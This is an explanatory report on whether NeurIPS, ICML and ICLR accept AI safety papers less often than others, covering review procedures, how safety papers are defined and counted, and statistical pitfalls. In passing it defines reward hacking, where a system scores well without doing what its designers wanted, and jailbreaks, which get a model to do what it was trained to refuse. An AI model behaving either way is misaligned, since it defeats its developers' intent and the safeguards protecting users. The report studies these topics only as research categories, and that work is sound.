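# Measuring whether AI safety papers are accepted less often at machine learning conferences

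## How conferences decide on papers, and what would count as a disadvantage

Unlike most sciences, machine learning publishes its leading work at conferences rather than in journals. Three conferences cover the whole field: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each is held once a year, receives roughly twenty thousand submissions or more, and rejects most of them. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of the 21,575 papers in its main track in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Institutions rely on acceptances when they award jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, as ICLR noted when it explained its submission policies for 2027.

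Some researchers believe that machine learning conferences accept AI safety papers less often than equally good papers on other subjects. A safety paper is one whose main aim is to prevent or measure harm from AI systems, though studies define the category differently. No published study appears to test this belief directly by comparing safety papers as a group with similar papers on other subjects. Most of the evidence comes from audits of research topics in general, and applying their findings to safety papers requires some care.

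### From submission to decision

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) describes the usual process in five steps. Authors submit a paper and the conference matches it with reviewers. The reviewers read it and write reviews. The conference releases all the reviews and ratings to the authors at once. Authors and reviewers then discuss the paper, and reviewers may change their scores. Finally, a senior reviewer called the area chair weighs the reviews and discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Authors and reviewers do not officially know each other's names during this process.

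When authors submit a paper, they pick a primary area from the conference's fixed list of subjects. ICLR's 2027 call for papers doesn't list safety as a separate topic, and the nearest entry is "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". The choice of area can affect who judges the paper. According to its main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. It also groups the senior area chairs, who supervise the area chairs, by subject, so that they can calibrate their decisions. This should make decisions more consistent within a subject, but it doesn't by itself make them consistent between subjects. If the reviewers in one area are all a bit harsh, an area chair who sees only that area has little to compare them with.

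Matching papers to reviewers is a known weak point. Reviewers usually bid for the papers they want, but in 2025 NeurIPS relied less on bids, because some reviewers had abused them, and more on automatic matching by OpenReview, the website all three conferences use for reviewing. The NeurIPS chairs thought this probably introduced a different kind of noise. They also conceded that the reviewer pool may lack expertise in new topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle where a community of experts is still forming. Kim and colleagues found that on average 17% of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change from one year to the next. Some lines of safety research are new enough for a shortage of expert reviewers to hurt them, but so is a lot of other machine learning research.

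Reviewers give scores as well as written comments. At ICML in 2026, they rated soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. NeurIPS uses nearly the same form, with "quality" and "clarity" in place of soundness and presentation. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, holding modest and exciting papers to the same technical standard. A complaint about a safety paper's experiments should therefore affect a different score than a complaint about its subject.

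The rules for author responses vary by conference. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper during the discussion. NeurIPS allows replies but no revisions, and ICML limits the exchange to three rounds of at most 5,000 characters each. Scores tend to be less reliable after the exchange than they look. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

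Area chairs use their judgment rather than simply averaging the reviewers' scores. NeurIPS tells them not to focus too much on the numbers, and ICML asks them to base recommendations on the content of the reviews. In 2025, many NeurIPS area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully, while others found serious problems in highly rated papers after the author response, and those papers were rejected. Senior area chairs, and the program chairs who run the whole process, can then ask for changes. So a preference for or against a subject can affect a paper's outcome in at least two places, the reviewers' scores and the step from scores to decision.

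Many papers never receive a decision. Organisers desk-reject some, meaning they reject them on procedural grounds such as excess length, a revealed author name or a reference to a publication that does not exist. Authors withdraw others, often after seeing bad reviews. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions that year, with 779 desk rejections, 5,042 withdrawals, 5,355 acceptances and 8,408 rejections. (These parts add up to 59 more than the total, a discrepancy too small to matter here.) The official acceptance rate of 27.4% divides acceptances by all valid submissions. Dividing by only the papers that received a decision gives 38.9%.

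Any comparison between subjects has to use one of those denominators throughout. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), a third-party count, gives an average score of 3.36 for withdrawn papers and 3.96 for rejected ones. If safety papers are withdrawn more readily than others after poor reviews, an acceptance rate based on decided papers will overstate how well safety papers do. Desk rejections raise a different problem, since many have nothing to do with the paper. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions, because each had an author who, as a reviewer, had broken the rules on using language models to write reviews.

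### What outsiders can see

ICLR makes nearly all of its submissions and reviews public. Reviews become visible while discussion is still under way, and after decisions are made, the conference adds authors' names to every submission, including rejected ones. It also keeps withdrawn papers online and reveals their authors immediately.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the area chair's report and the author discussion for accepted papers. It publishes a rejected paper, with its authors' names, only if they opt in within two weeks of notification. ICML has done the same since it began publishing reviews in 2025. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how well acceptance can be predicted, describes both venues as publishing only accepted papers, and took its OpenReview submissions from ICLR alone. The description leaves out the opt-in, but using only ICLR was sensible because authors who opt in are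 unlikely to resemble those who don't. Some, for example, will think the reviewers got it badly wrong. Without the rest of the rejected papers, outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate for safety papers at NeurIPS or ICML from these records.

This is why research on the question depends so heavily on ICLR, and even ICLR's record is incomplete. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that for ICLR 2026 only authors and organisers can see the revision history. The public PDF of an accepted paper is the final version, which the authors polished after acceptance, while the public PDF of a rejected paper is the version the reviewers read. The study searched the Internet Archive for the reviewed versions of accepted papers and recovered 16. The 2024 record is about as bad, and *PaperScorer* dropped that year. These gaps don't affect a count of acceptances,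 but they do affect any study that asks new judges which papers are better, because the accepted papers have had an extra round of improvement.

### The identity leak at ICLR 2026

A data leak disrupted reviewing in the most recent complete year of ICLR data. On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already used it to collect details of more than ten thousand ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's total, and was circulating them. People then reported attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and outsiders harassing reviewers or offering them bribes. The bug may have been exploited since 11 November, so the organisers could not tell which parts of the discussion were unaffected.

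The organizers froze the discussion, restored the text and scores of all reviews to what they were when it began, and assigned every paper a new area chair. The new area chairs read the original reviews and any discussion that had taken place, and tried to infer what would have happened if the discussion had continued.

So the public ICLR 2026 scores are the reviewers' first opinions, whereas the 2025 scores are final. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which measures how far different reviews of the same paper repeat each other, labels the two years this way. Paper Copilot gives a mean score of 4.21 for 2026 and 5.12 for 2025, and among accepted papers 5.39 and 6.43. These averages don't show how much of the drop came from the reset, because the papers and the competition also changed. Submissions rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, and the acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, according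 to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026).

The reset lowered scores, but a bigger problem for comparing subjects is that the new area chairs could read the authors' replies, while the restored scores do not reflect them. If the replies for safety papers were unusually good, those papers would be accepted more often than others with the same recorded score, which would look like favouritism. Unusually poor replies would create the appearance of bias against safety papers. ICLR reports that the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance resembled that of earlier years, but safety papers are a small enough share of the conference that they could have departed from this pattern without noticeably changing the overall result.

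### Four things "disadvantage" could mean

People who say that safety papers have a harder time may be referring to different quantities. In the formulas below, a negative gap means that safety papers do worse.

The raw gap is the difference in acceptance rate between safety papers and other papers with nothing held fixed:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{safety}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{other})$$

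The same-score gap is the difference between safety papers and other papers with the same average reviewer score $r$:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{safety}, r) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{other}, r)$$

The equal-quality gap has the same form, with scientific quality $q$ in place of the score. It is the difference in acceptance between safety papers and other papers that are equally good. Most complaints are about this gap, but nobody can observe $q$.

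Deterrence occurs when authors expect a rejection and so decide not to submit a paper, or change its subject or framing before they do. They might send it to a workshop instead, or remove the word "safety" from the title. Deterrence is not a difference in acceptance rates, but in principle one can measure it by counting the submissions lost or altered.

In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that, among 50,289 ICLR papers, a paper's topic helps predict acceptance even after accounting for its score and year. They add that papers with equal scores are not necessarily equally good, and that some of the topic effects may be justified.

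An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A conference receives 100 safety papers and 1,000 others. Of the safety papers, 80 are strong and 20 weak; of the others, 400 are strong and 600 weak. Reviewers give each paper a high or low score, and they mark safety papers down. Half of the strong safety papers get a high score, compared with three quarters of the strong other papers. No weak safety papers get a high score, but one in six of the weak other papers does. The area chairs suspect this bias, so they accept safety papers more often than other papers with the same score, but not by enough to make up for it.

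| Invented data | Safety papers accepted | Other papers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 48 of 100 (48%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | +10 points |
| High score | 36 of 40 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +10 points |
| Low score | 12 of 60 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | +10 points |
| Strong papers | 44 of 80 (55%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | −7.5 points |
| Weak papers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 130 of 600 (21.7%) | −1.7 points |

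Safety papers are ahead by ten points in both the raw gap and the same-score gap. But at either level of quality, a safety paper is less likely to be accepted than a paper on another topic. An analyst with public records could fill in the top three rows and would probably conclude that the conference is lenient towards safety papers.

To include deterrence, suppose another 120 safety papers, 20 strong and 100 weak, were never submitted because their authors expected rejection. Had they been submitted and treated the same way, the conference would have accepted 79 of 220 safety papers, or 35.9%, and the raw gap would have been about −2 points. The raw gap was positive only because so many weaker safety papers were not submitted.

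### Confounders and mediators

The example works because the reviewer score is a mediator, a step through which topic affects the decision. Reviewers who dislike a subject give it lower scores, which lead to rejections. Comparing only papers with the same score hides this part of the effect. The acceptance gap between same-score papers can even reverse, as it does above. When reviewers mark down good safety papers, the safety papers at any given score are better on average than the other papers with that score, so an area chair who reads them has a reason to accept more of them. The same-score gap is still worth measuring because it isolates what happens between score and decision, but it doesn't measure the whole effect.

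A confounder is something that affects both whether a paper is about safety and whether it gets in. The authors' experience is a likely one. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the program committee. According to ICLR, the conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. If newcomers write a larger share of safety papers than of other papers, the raw acceptance rate for safety papers will be lower even if every reviewer is indifferent to the subject. If well-known laboratories write a larger share, the raw comparison will understate any disadvantage.

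Authors' reputations seem to affect ratings partly because reviewers recognize who wrote the paper. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) linked every ICLR 2026 submission to its authors' institutions and publication records, then split the papers by whether a preprint had appeared on arXiv before reviewing began. Ratings rose with the authors' reputation in both groups, but more steeply for papers with early preprints, which made the names easy to find. The difference was concentrated at the borderline ratings, where acceptance is decided. Papers with early preprints may differ from the rest in other ways, so the preprints may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a fair comparison of subjects should account for preprints as well as authors' identities.

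An analyst should adjust for confounders but, when estimating the total effect of topic, not for mediators. It is not always easy to tell which is which. If safety experiments are often weaker because the researchers cannot get access to the best models, for example, lower quality is partly a consequence of the topic. Whether to hold quality fixed then depends on whether the analyst is studying the reviewers or the conditions under which safety researchers work.

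### The claim of unfair treatment, premise by premise

Statements by conference organisers support both sides of this argument, though they concern subjects in general, not safety specifically. NeurIPS tells its area chairs to counter biases they perceive in the reviews and warns that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", which it says benefits papers on more mainstream approaches. The ICLR chairs give a reason why unequal treatment of subjects might be legitimate. They say that reviewers judge correctness, which is mostly objective, and significance, which is "entirely subjective", and that a research community is defined by its shared taste in problems and solutions. On that view, a community that rejects papers about a problem it finds uninteresting is doing part of its job.

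Applied to safety, the claim of unfair treatment needs four premises:

1. Safety papers fare worse.
2. They are not weaker than other papers.
3. Their topic is the cause.
4. No legitimate standard explains the difference.

The easiest premise to check, at least at ICLR, is that safety papers are accepted less often. Checking it requires a list of all submissions, a rule for deciding which are about safety, and the decisions. A negative raw gap would support the premise but wouldn't settle anything else. A positive gap wouldn't refute the complaint, because safety papers could still do worse than other papers of the same quality, as in the imaginary conference. Neither result would be much evidence about deterrence. Studying that requires evidence about papers that authors held back or rewrote, such as surveys of authors or drafts that later appeared elsewhere.

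Showing that safety papers are not weaker requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reviewers who may be biased. Later citations and new ratings by other experts are two quality proxies, or measurable stand-ins for scientific quality. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a third source of information. Authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and ICML flags papers where this ranking and the reviewers' scores differ greatly. An author's ranking compares only that author's papers, so it would help most with people who write about both safety and other topics.

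Testing whether topic itself affects acceptance calls for matching each safety paper with other papers that are similar in measured ways, such as author experience and whether there is a preprint. Matched papers will always differ in ways that nobody measured, so an experiment that changed a paper's framing but not its science would be much more convincing. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on reviewing routinely, with approval from an ethics board, though its 2026 experiment concerns reviewers' use of language models.

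Whether a legitimate standard explains the difference depends partly on the standards, which vary somewhat between conferences. ICML tells area chairs to accept papers that are sound, well written, non-redundant and "useful to at least some fraction of the ICML community". Under that rule, it is hard to justify rejecting a good safety paper merely because most reviewers don't care about the subject, as long as some people at the conference do. The ICLR chairs' remarks about collective taste make such a rejection easier to justify.

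Other standards could be harder for safety papers to meet, even if reviewers aren't hostile to the subject. The NeurIPS code of ethics requires responsible disclosure when a paper exposes a security flaw in a system, and unaddressed ethical problems are grounds for the lowest score. NeurIPS also says it sets a high bar for papers that present negative results or a risky idea with only preliminary evidence. If safety researchers write more papers of these kinds, their papers will be rejected more often under rules that apply to everyone.

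Subscores and written reviews are the best data on this premise. If safety papers score lower than other papers on soundness, the papers themselves may well be weaker. If they match other papers on soundness but score lower on significance, reviewers' taste is the more likely explanation, and the question becomes whether a conference should enforce that taste. The subscores are not independent, since a reviewer who dislikes a paper may lower all of them. Counting how often the written reviews of safety papers object to the evidence, and how often to the choice of problem, can help separate the two explanations.

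## Which papers count as safety papers

Conferences don't keep a list of safety papers, so an analyst who wants to compare them with other papers has to make one. The list can come from the primary area that authors chose, from keywords in titles and abstracts, or from a language model that classifies each abstract. The choice greatly affects which papers count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a narrower definition to 1,882 papers that an earlier study had counted as safety papers, and only 27.3% of them qualified.

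### The areas authors choose

The easiest rule to apply is to classify papers by their primary area. Authors choose it before review, so the acceptance decision can't influence it, and ICLR records it for rejected papers too.

The breadth of the areas is a problem. ICLR's 2024, 2026 and 2027 calls for papers all had the same catch-all entry for fairness, safety and privacy. But the ICLR 2026 submission records use a different label, "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". An analyst who searched those records for the wording in the call would miss the whole area. Putting "alignment" first may also have changed which papers authors file there, so a change in the area's acceptance rate from one year to the next could reflect a different mix of papers.

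Two ICLR 2026 submissions show how broad this area is. One is about training a shared model without pooling participants' private data. The other describes an attack on image compression systems that distorts the decoded pictures. Both fit the label, but few people who complain about the treatment of AI safety research have papers like these in mind.

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* put safety under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", together with fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy and strategic behavior. Many people count interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, as safety research. ICLR gives interpretability a separate topic, "visualization or interpretation of learned representations". An interpretability paper could therefore fall inside the safety area at NeurIPS and outside it at ICLR.

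The areas also miss safety papers, because authors choose only one area per paper. Someone who writes about reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, could reasonably file the paper under reinforcement learning.

### Keywords

A keyword search can find safety papers in any area. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, drawing on surveys of each field. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for these terms and kept every paper with at least one match.

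The lists were tested on 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety list matched 90.67% of the safety papers and 41.3% of the others. Some of these false matches occur because the list includes "testing", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", which are common throughout machine learning, as well as more specific terms like "scalable oversight", which is rarely used outside safety research.

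The error rate for ordinary machine learning papers must be lower than 41.3%, since only 1,970 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers (12.8%) matched any term on either list. But when safety papers are rare, even a low error rate can produce many wrong matches. Suppose 500 of 10,000 submissions are about safety. A list that matches 90% of those and 5% of the other 9,500 finds 450 safety papers and 475 others, so more than half of its matches are about something else.

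Roytburg and Miller therefore added a second filter. They gave the title and abstract of each matching paper to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This removed 45% of the papers, leaving 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

Roytburg and Miller used the filter only to decide which papers to keep. They assigned the final labels by keyword, counting a paper as "pure" safety if all its matches came from the safety list. A fairness paper that mentioned "testing" and used none of the ethics terms would count as pure safety, even if the language model had correctly recognised it as ethics.

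### Classification by a language model

A language model can also do all the classification. This helps with words like "alignment", which can refer to a model's values or to lining up two images.

A public tracker released in 2026 used this method on all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

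- AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers, assigned each to one of 17 subdomains, and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric. The safety share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Because the tracker has no rejected papers, this rise can't show whether safety papers are more or less likely to be accepted than other papers.

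Silva used a similar method on 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the same three. The safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. In a first pass that favoured inclusion, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 3,172 papers as safety papers. A newer version of the model then rated how central safety was to each one and dropped those where it was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

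| Subdomain | Tracker | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
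| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 |

Most papers in both counts are about interpretability, methods for training models to behave as intended, or attacks on models. Very few are about control, which is limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Very few are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. Researchers may not submit much work on these two topics to the main conferences.

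The two studies found similar shares for 2025, with 6.1% of accepted papers in the tracker and 6.4% in Silva's larger set of conferences. But their four classes are nearly the same and both used DeepSeek models, so they probably share many mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the figures are right.

Silva checked for mistakes by rerunning part of the classification with Gemma 4, a model from a different family than DeepSeek. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics papers. They agreed on 85% about whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was only 0.46. One of the study's authors then judged the disagreements. On the first question, the author sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and all 18 were papers that DeepSeek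 had wrongly kept. On the second, the author sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34. This check can't find papers that both models got wrong.

The tracker's write-up gives no error rate, although its developers published the prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper. They concede that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and that their count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They didn't measure papers' relevance to existential risk because, they say, language models judged it poorly.

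Most of the papers in the tracker's safety class come from outside the dedicated safety community, so the class is poorly suited to testing whether conferences treat that community badly. A search of the full texts found that only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The developers think the search missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

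### Four borderline papers

Some definitions are much wider than either of these. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the field as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". ETO, a project that tracks research on emerging technology, includes any research on making AI systems perform their tasks in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects, a definition that much ordinary engineering would meet.

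Four imaginary papers show where the rules part ways:

| Paper | ICLR 2026 area | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak attack on a chatbot | Probably the area that includes safety | Safety | Safety |
| Preference tuning that makes a chatbot more helpful | Several are plausible | Depends on the abstract | Depends on the abstract |
| A certified robustness bound for an image classifier | Several are plausible | Safety | Reliability |
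| A fairness audit of a hiring model | The area that includes safety | Ethics | Ethics |

Papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, are easy to classify as safety papers. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research, and Roytburg and Miller include "jailbreaking" on their list.

Robustness research includes work on certified bounds, which are mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input can't change a model's output. Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety. Silva counts it as safety for language models and agents but as reliability for narrow vision models. Disagreements like this one account for much of the poor overlap between the two studies. Silva classified 31.0% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as reliability. Silva classified another 32.1% as general machine learning, often because the papers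 used safety vocabulary in another sense.

Preference tuning is harder to classify. It trains a model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and researchers often call it alignment whether the aim is to make the model less harmful or just more useful. If a safety paper must aim mainly to prevent or measure harm, a paper that only improves helpfulness doesn't qualify. But a classifier given only the title and abstract may well include such a paper if they mention "aligning models with human values" and exclude it if they mention "better responses", even when the method is identical. Alignment training is the tracker's second-largest subdomain, so this could affect hundreds of papers.

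The fairness audit measures harm, so it would count under that definition. But Silva and the tracker put such work in a separate ethics class, while ICLR's area groups it with safety. Either choice is defensible, but an acceptance rate calculated under one definition shouldn't be used to answer a complaint made under the other.

### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a conference accepts 20% of safety papers and 30% of other papers, and that 40% of the papers an analyst has labelled safety are really about something else. The labelled group's acceptance rate will be

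$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 24\%.$$

The true gap of 10 points now looks like about 6. Missed safety papers shrink it a little further, because they lower the acceptance rate of the comparison group. If $p$ is the share of labelled papers that really are about safety, and $m$ is the share of unlabelled papers that are, then

$$\text{observed gap} = (p - m) \times \text{true gap}.$$

An error rate of 40% is realistic for a crude method of identifying safety papers. Roytburg and Miller's second filter removed 45% of the papers that their keywords had found, and Silva's second pass removed 31% of the papers that the first pass had classified as safety papers.

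An analyst can estimate $p$ and $m$ by checking a random sample of each group by hand and then divide the observed gap by $p - m$. Recovering the lost precision is harder, because detecting a 6-point gap as reliably as a 10-point gap takes nearly three times as many papers.

The formula also assumes that the mislabelled papers are accepted at the same rate as the group they belong to. If the mislabelled 40% came from a popular subject with a 45% acceptance rate, the labelled group would have a 30% acceptance rate and the measured gap would be zero. If they came from a subject with a 10% acceptance rate, the labelled group's rate would be 16% and the measured gap would be 14 points.

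Labelling errors can depend on the acceptance decision, since only accepted papers get a final revision. The tracker's developers found 45 ICML 2026 papers whose titles had changed significantly since submission. If some authors add safety language at that stage, a classifier that reads the final abstracts will count extra accepted papers as safety papers. Analysts should classify the titles and abstracts that reviewers saw, where those are available.

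### Opposite effects in different subfields

Even if every safety paper is labelled correctly, their overall acceptance rate can be misleading, because safety research covers several subjects with different reviewers. For example, a conference might accept 30% of non-safety papers, 40% of 300 interpretability papers and 20% of 300 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It would then accept 180 of the 600 safety papers, or 30%, so the pooled gap would be zero even though red-teaming papers are accepted much less often than non-safety papers and interpretability papers much more often.

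The mix of topics among safety papers also changes over time. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of accepted safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Suppose submissions shifted in the same way, and a conference always accepted 35% of papers in this group and 25% of other safety papers. The overall acceptance rate for safety papers would fall from 30.6% to 28.3%. Reviewers would seem to have turned against safety, even though the acceptance rate within each group stayed the same.

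Reporting each subfield separately would solve this problem only for the large ones. If a conference accepted 9 of 30 control papers, the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate would run from about 17% to 48%, which is compatible with control papers being accepted less often, more often or as often as other papers. The tracker found nine accepted control papers across all three conferences in eight years.

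## Acceptance rates by area and keyword

Even after an analyst has decided which papers are about safety, their acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions for 2026, or 38.9% of the papers that received a decision. Xu and colleagues leave out papers withdrawn before three reviewers had reported, which gives 18,790 submissions and an acceptance rate of 28.5% for the same year.

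Published acceptance rates for ICLR 2025 differ for the same reason. *ReviewerToo* (2025) lists 3,708 acceptances among 11,672 submissions, or 31.8%. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) lists 3,704 among 8,629, or 42.9%, because it counts only accepted and rejected papers. Anyone who compared the rate for safety papers from one source with the rate for the whole conference from the other would find a gap of 11 points even if safety papers were accepted at the same rate as the whole conference.

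### How withdrawals distort a comparison

Even with the same denominator for both groups, different withdrawal rates can create or hide a gap. If $w$ is the share of a group's submissions that never reach a decision, then

$$\text{rate among decided papers} = \frac{\text{rate among all submissions}}{1 - w}.$$

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 safety papers and 1,000 others, and accepts 300 of each. Authors withdraw 350 of the safety papers and 250 of the others. Among decided papers, the acceptance rates are 46% for safety and 40% for the rest, so safety papers seem to have a six-point advantage that comes entirely from withdrawals. If the conference instead accepts only 260 of the safety papers, both rates among decided papers are 40%, which hides a real four-point gap among all submissions (26% for safety and 30% for the rest).

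It is usually better to count withdrawn papers as rejections. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that withdrawn papers resemble rejected ones, with lower scores and longer lists of weaknesses than accepted papers. But some withdrawn papers would have been accepted if their authors had responded to the reviews instead. Counting these as rejections gives a group that withdraws papers more readily a lower acceptance rate, even if reviewers and area chairs treat it like any other. An analyst should therefore report the withdrawal rate alongside the acceptance rate.

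Changing the denominator doesn't make acceptance rates at NeurIPS reliable, because most rejected papers are missing from the public data. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their ICLR audit on NeurIPS 2024, which had about 15,650 submissions. They found public reviews for roughly 4,562 accepted papers and 268 rejected ones, which would imply an acceptance rate of 94%.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result and suit some writing on AI risk and governance. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) covers 96 ICML submissions, of which 73 (76%) were accepted, and 95 NeurIPS submissions, of which 40 (42%) were accepted. These percentages are not acceptance rates, because rejected papers that authors later withdrew are not public.

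### Working backwards from accepted papers

Counts of accepted safety papers are much easier to find than acceptance rates. For example, the public tracker described earlier puts the safety share of accepted papers at 8.3% in 2026. Calculating an acceptance rate also requires the safety share of submissions.

Let a conference receive $N$ submissions, $S$ of them about safety, and accept $A$ papers, $A_s$ of them about safety. The safety share of accepted papers is $A_s/A$ and the safety share of submissions is $S/N$. Dividing the first by the second gives $(A_s/S) \times (N/A)$, and multiplying that by the overall acceptance rate $A/N$ leaves the rate for safety papers:

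$$\frac{A_s}{S} = \frac{A}{N} \times \frac{A_s/A}{S/N}.$$

In words, safety papers do better than average if their share of accepted papers is larger than their share of submissions. The table applies this to a conference that accepts 27% of all papers and where safety papers make up 8.3% of those accepted. (The tracker's figure combines ICLR and ICML, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for either.)

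| Safety share of submissions | Safety papers accepted | Other papers accepted | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 32.0% | 26.6% | +5.4 points |
| 8.3% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 22.4% | 27.5% | −5.1 points |
| 12% | 18.7% | 28.1% | −9.5 points |

If safety papers made up 10% of submissions rather than 7%, a clear advantage would become a clear disadvantage. The rising safety share in the tracker is therefore not evidence of fair treatment. If the safety share of submissions rose even faster, safety papers became less likely to be accepted, relative to other papers, than they used to be. A small share of accepted papers is not evidence of bias either, since authors may have submitted very few safety papers.

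The submission share and the accepted share have to come from the same classifier. Even then, the final revision of accepted papers can distort the result. If the true acceptance rate for safety papers is 27%, and the classifier recognises 90% of the accepted ones but only 80% of the rejected ones, the measured rate will be 29.4%.

### The societal area at ICLR in 2023 and 2024

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest figure to a published acceptance rate for safety papers. Its dataset contains 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, of which the conference accepted 2,235, or 31.2%. Papers withdrawn after the reviews came out count as rejected. The acceptance rate was 30% in "societal considerations", the area that includes fairness, safety and privacy.

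Whether the difference between 30% and 31.2% is meaningful depends on how many papers the area had. Liang (2026) counts 535 in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. Sampling error matters even though the record includes every submission, because luck plays a large part in each decision. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) estimated by simulation that a second round of reviewing would have accepted only 66% of the papers that ICLR accepted in 2020. An area's acceptance rate in one year is therefore a noisy measure of how the conference tends to treat it.

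For a group of $n$ papers with acceptance rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an acceptance rate of 31%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way for 535 papers and about 13 points for 50. The next table combines Zhang and colleagues' acceptance rates with Liang's counts.

| ICLR 2024 area | Papers | Accepted | Margin of error |
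|---|---|---|---|
| Societal considerations | 535 | 30% | ±3.9 points |
| Optimization | 312 | 31% | ±5.1 points |
| Robotics, autonomy, planning | 177 | 32% | ±6.9 points |
| Learning theory | 211 | 50% | ±6.7 points |

The societal area's acceptance rate is indistinguishable from the conference average. Learning theory, which studies mathematically what algorithms can learn, is almost six standard errors above the average, so acceptance rates clearly differ between areas at ICLR. Zhang and colleagues single out these four of the 20 areas because a language model's ranking of the same papers differed strongly from the human decisions there, so the four are not a representative selection.

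The societal area seems to have done worse at ICLR 2023. The same study reports an acceptance rate of 25% for the area, compared with 36% for robotics, 43% for learning theory and 32.1% for the whole conference (1,563 of 4,866 papers). The study doesn't report how many papers the area had, but if its share of the conference was the same as a year later, it had about 360. With that many papers, a seven-point difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

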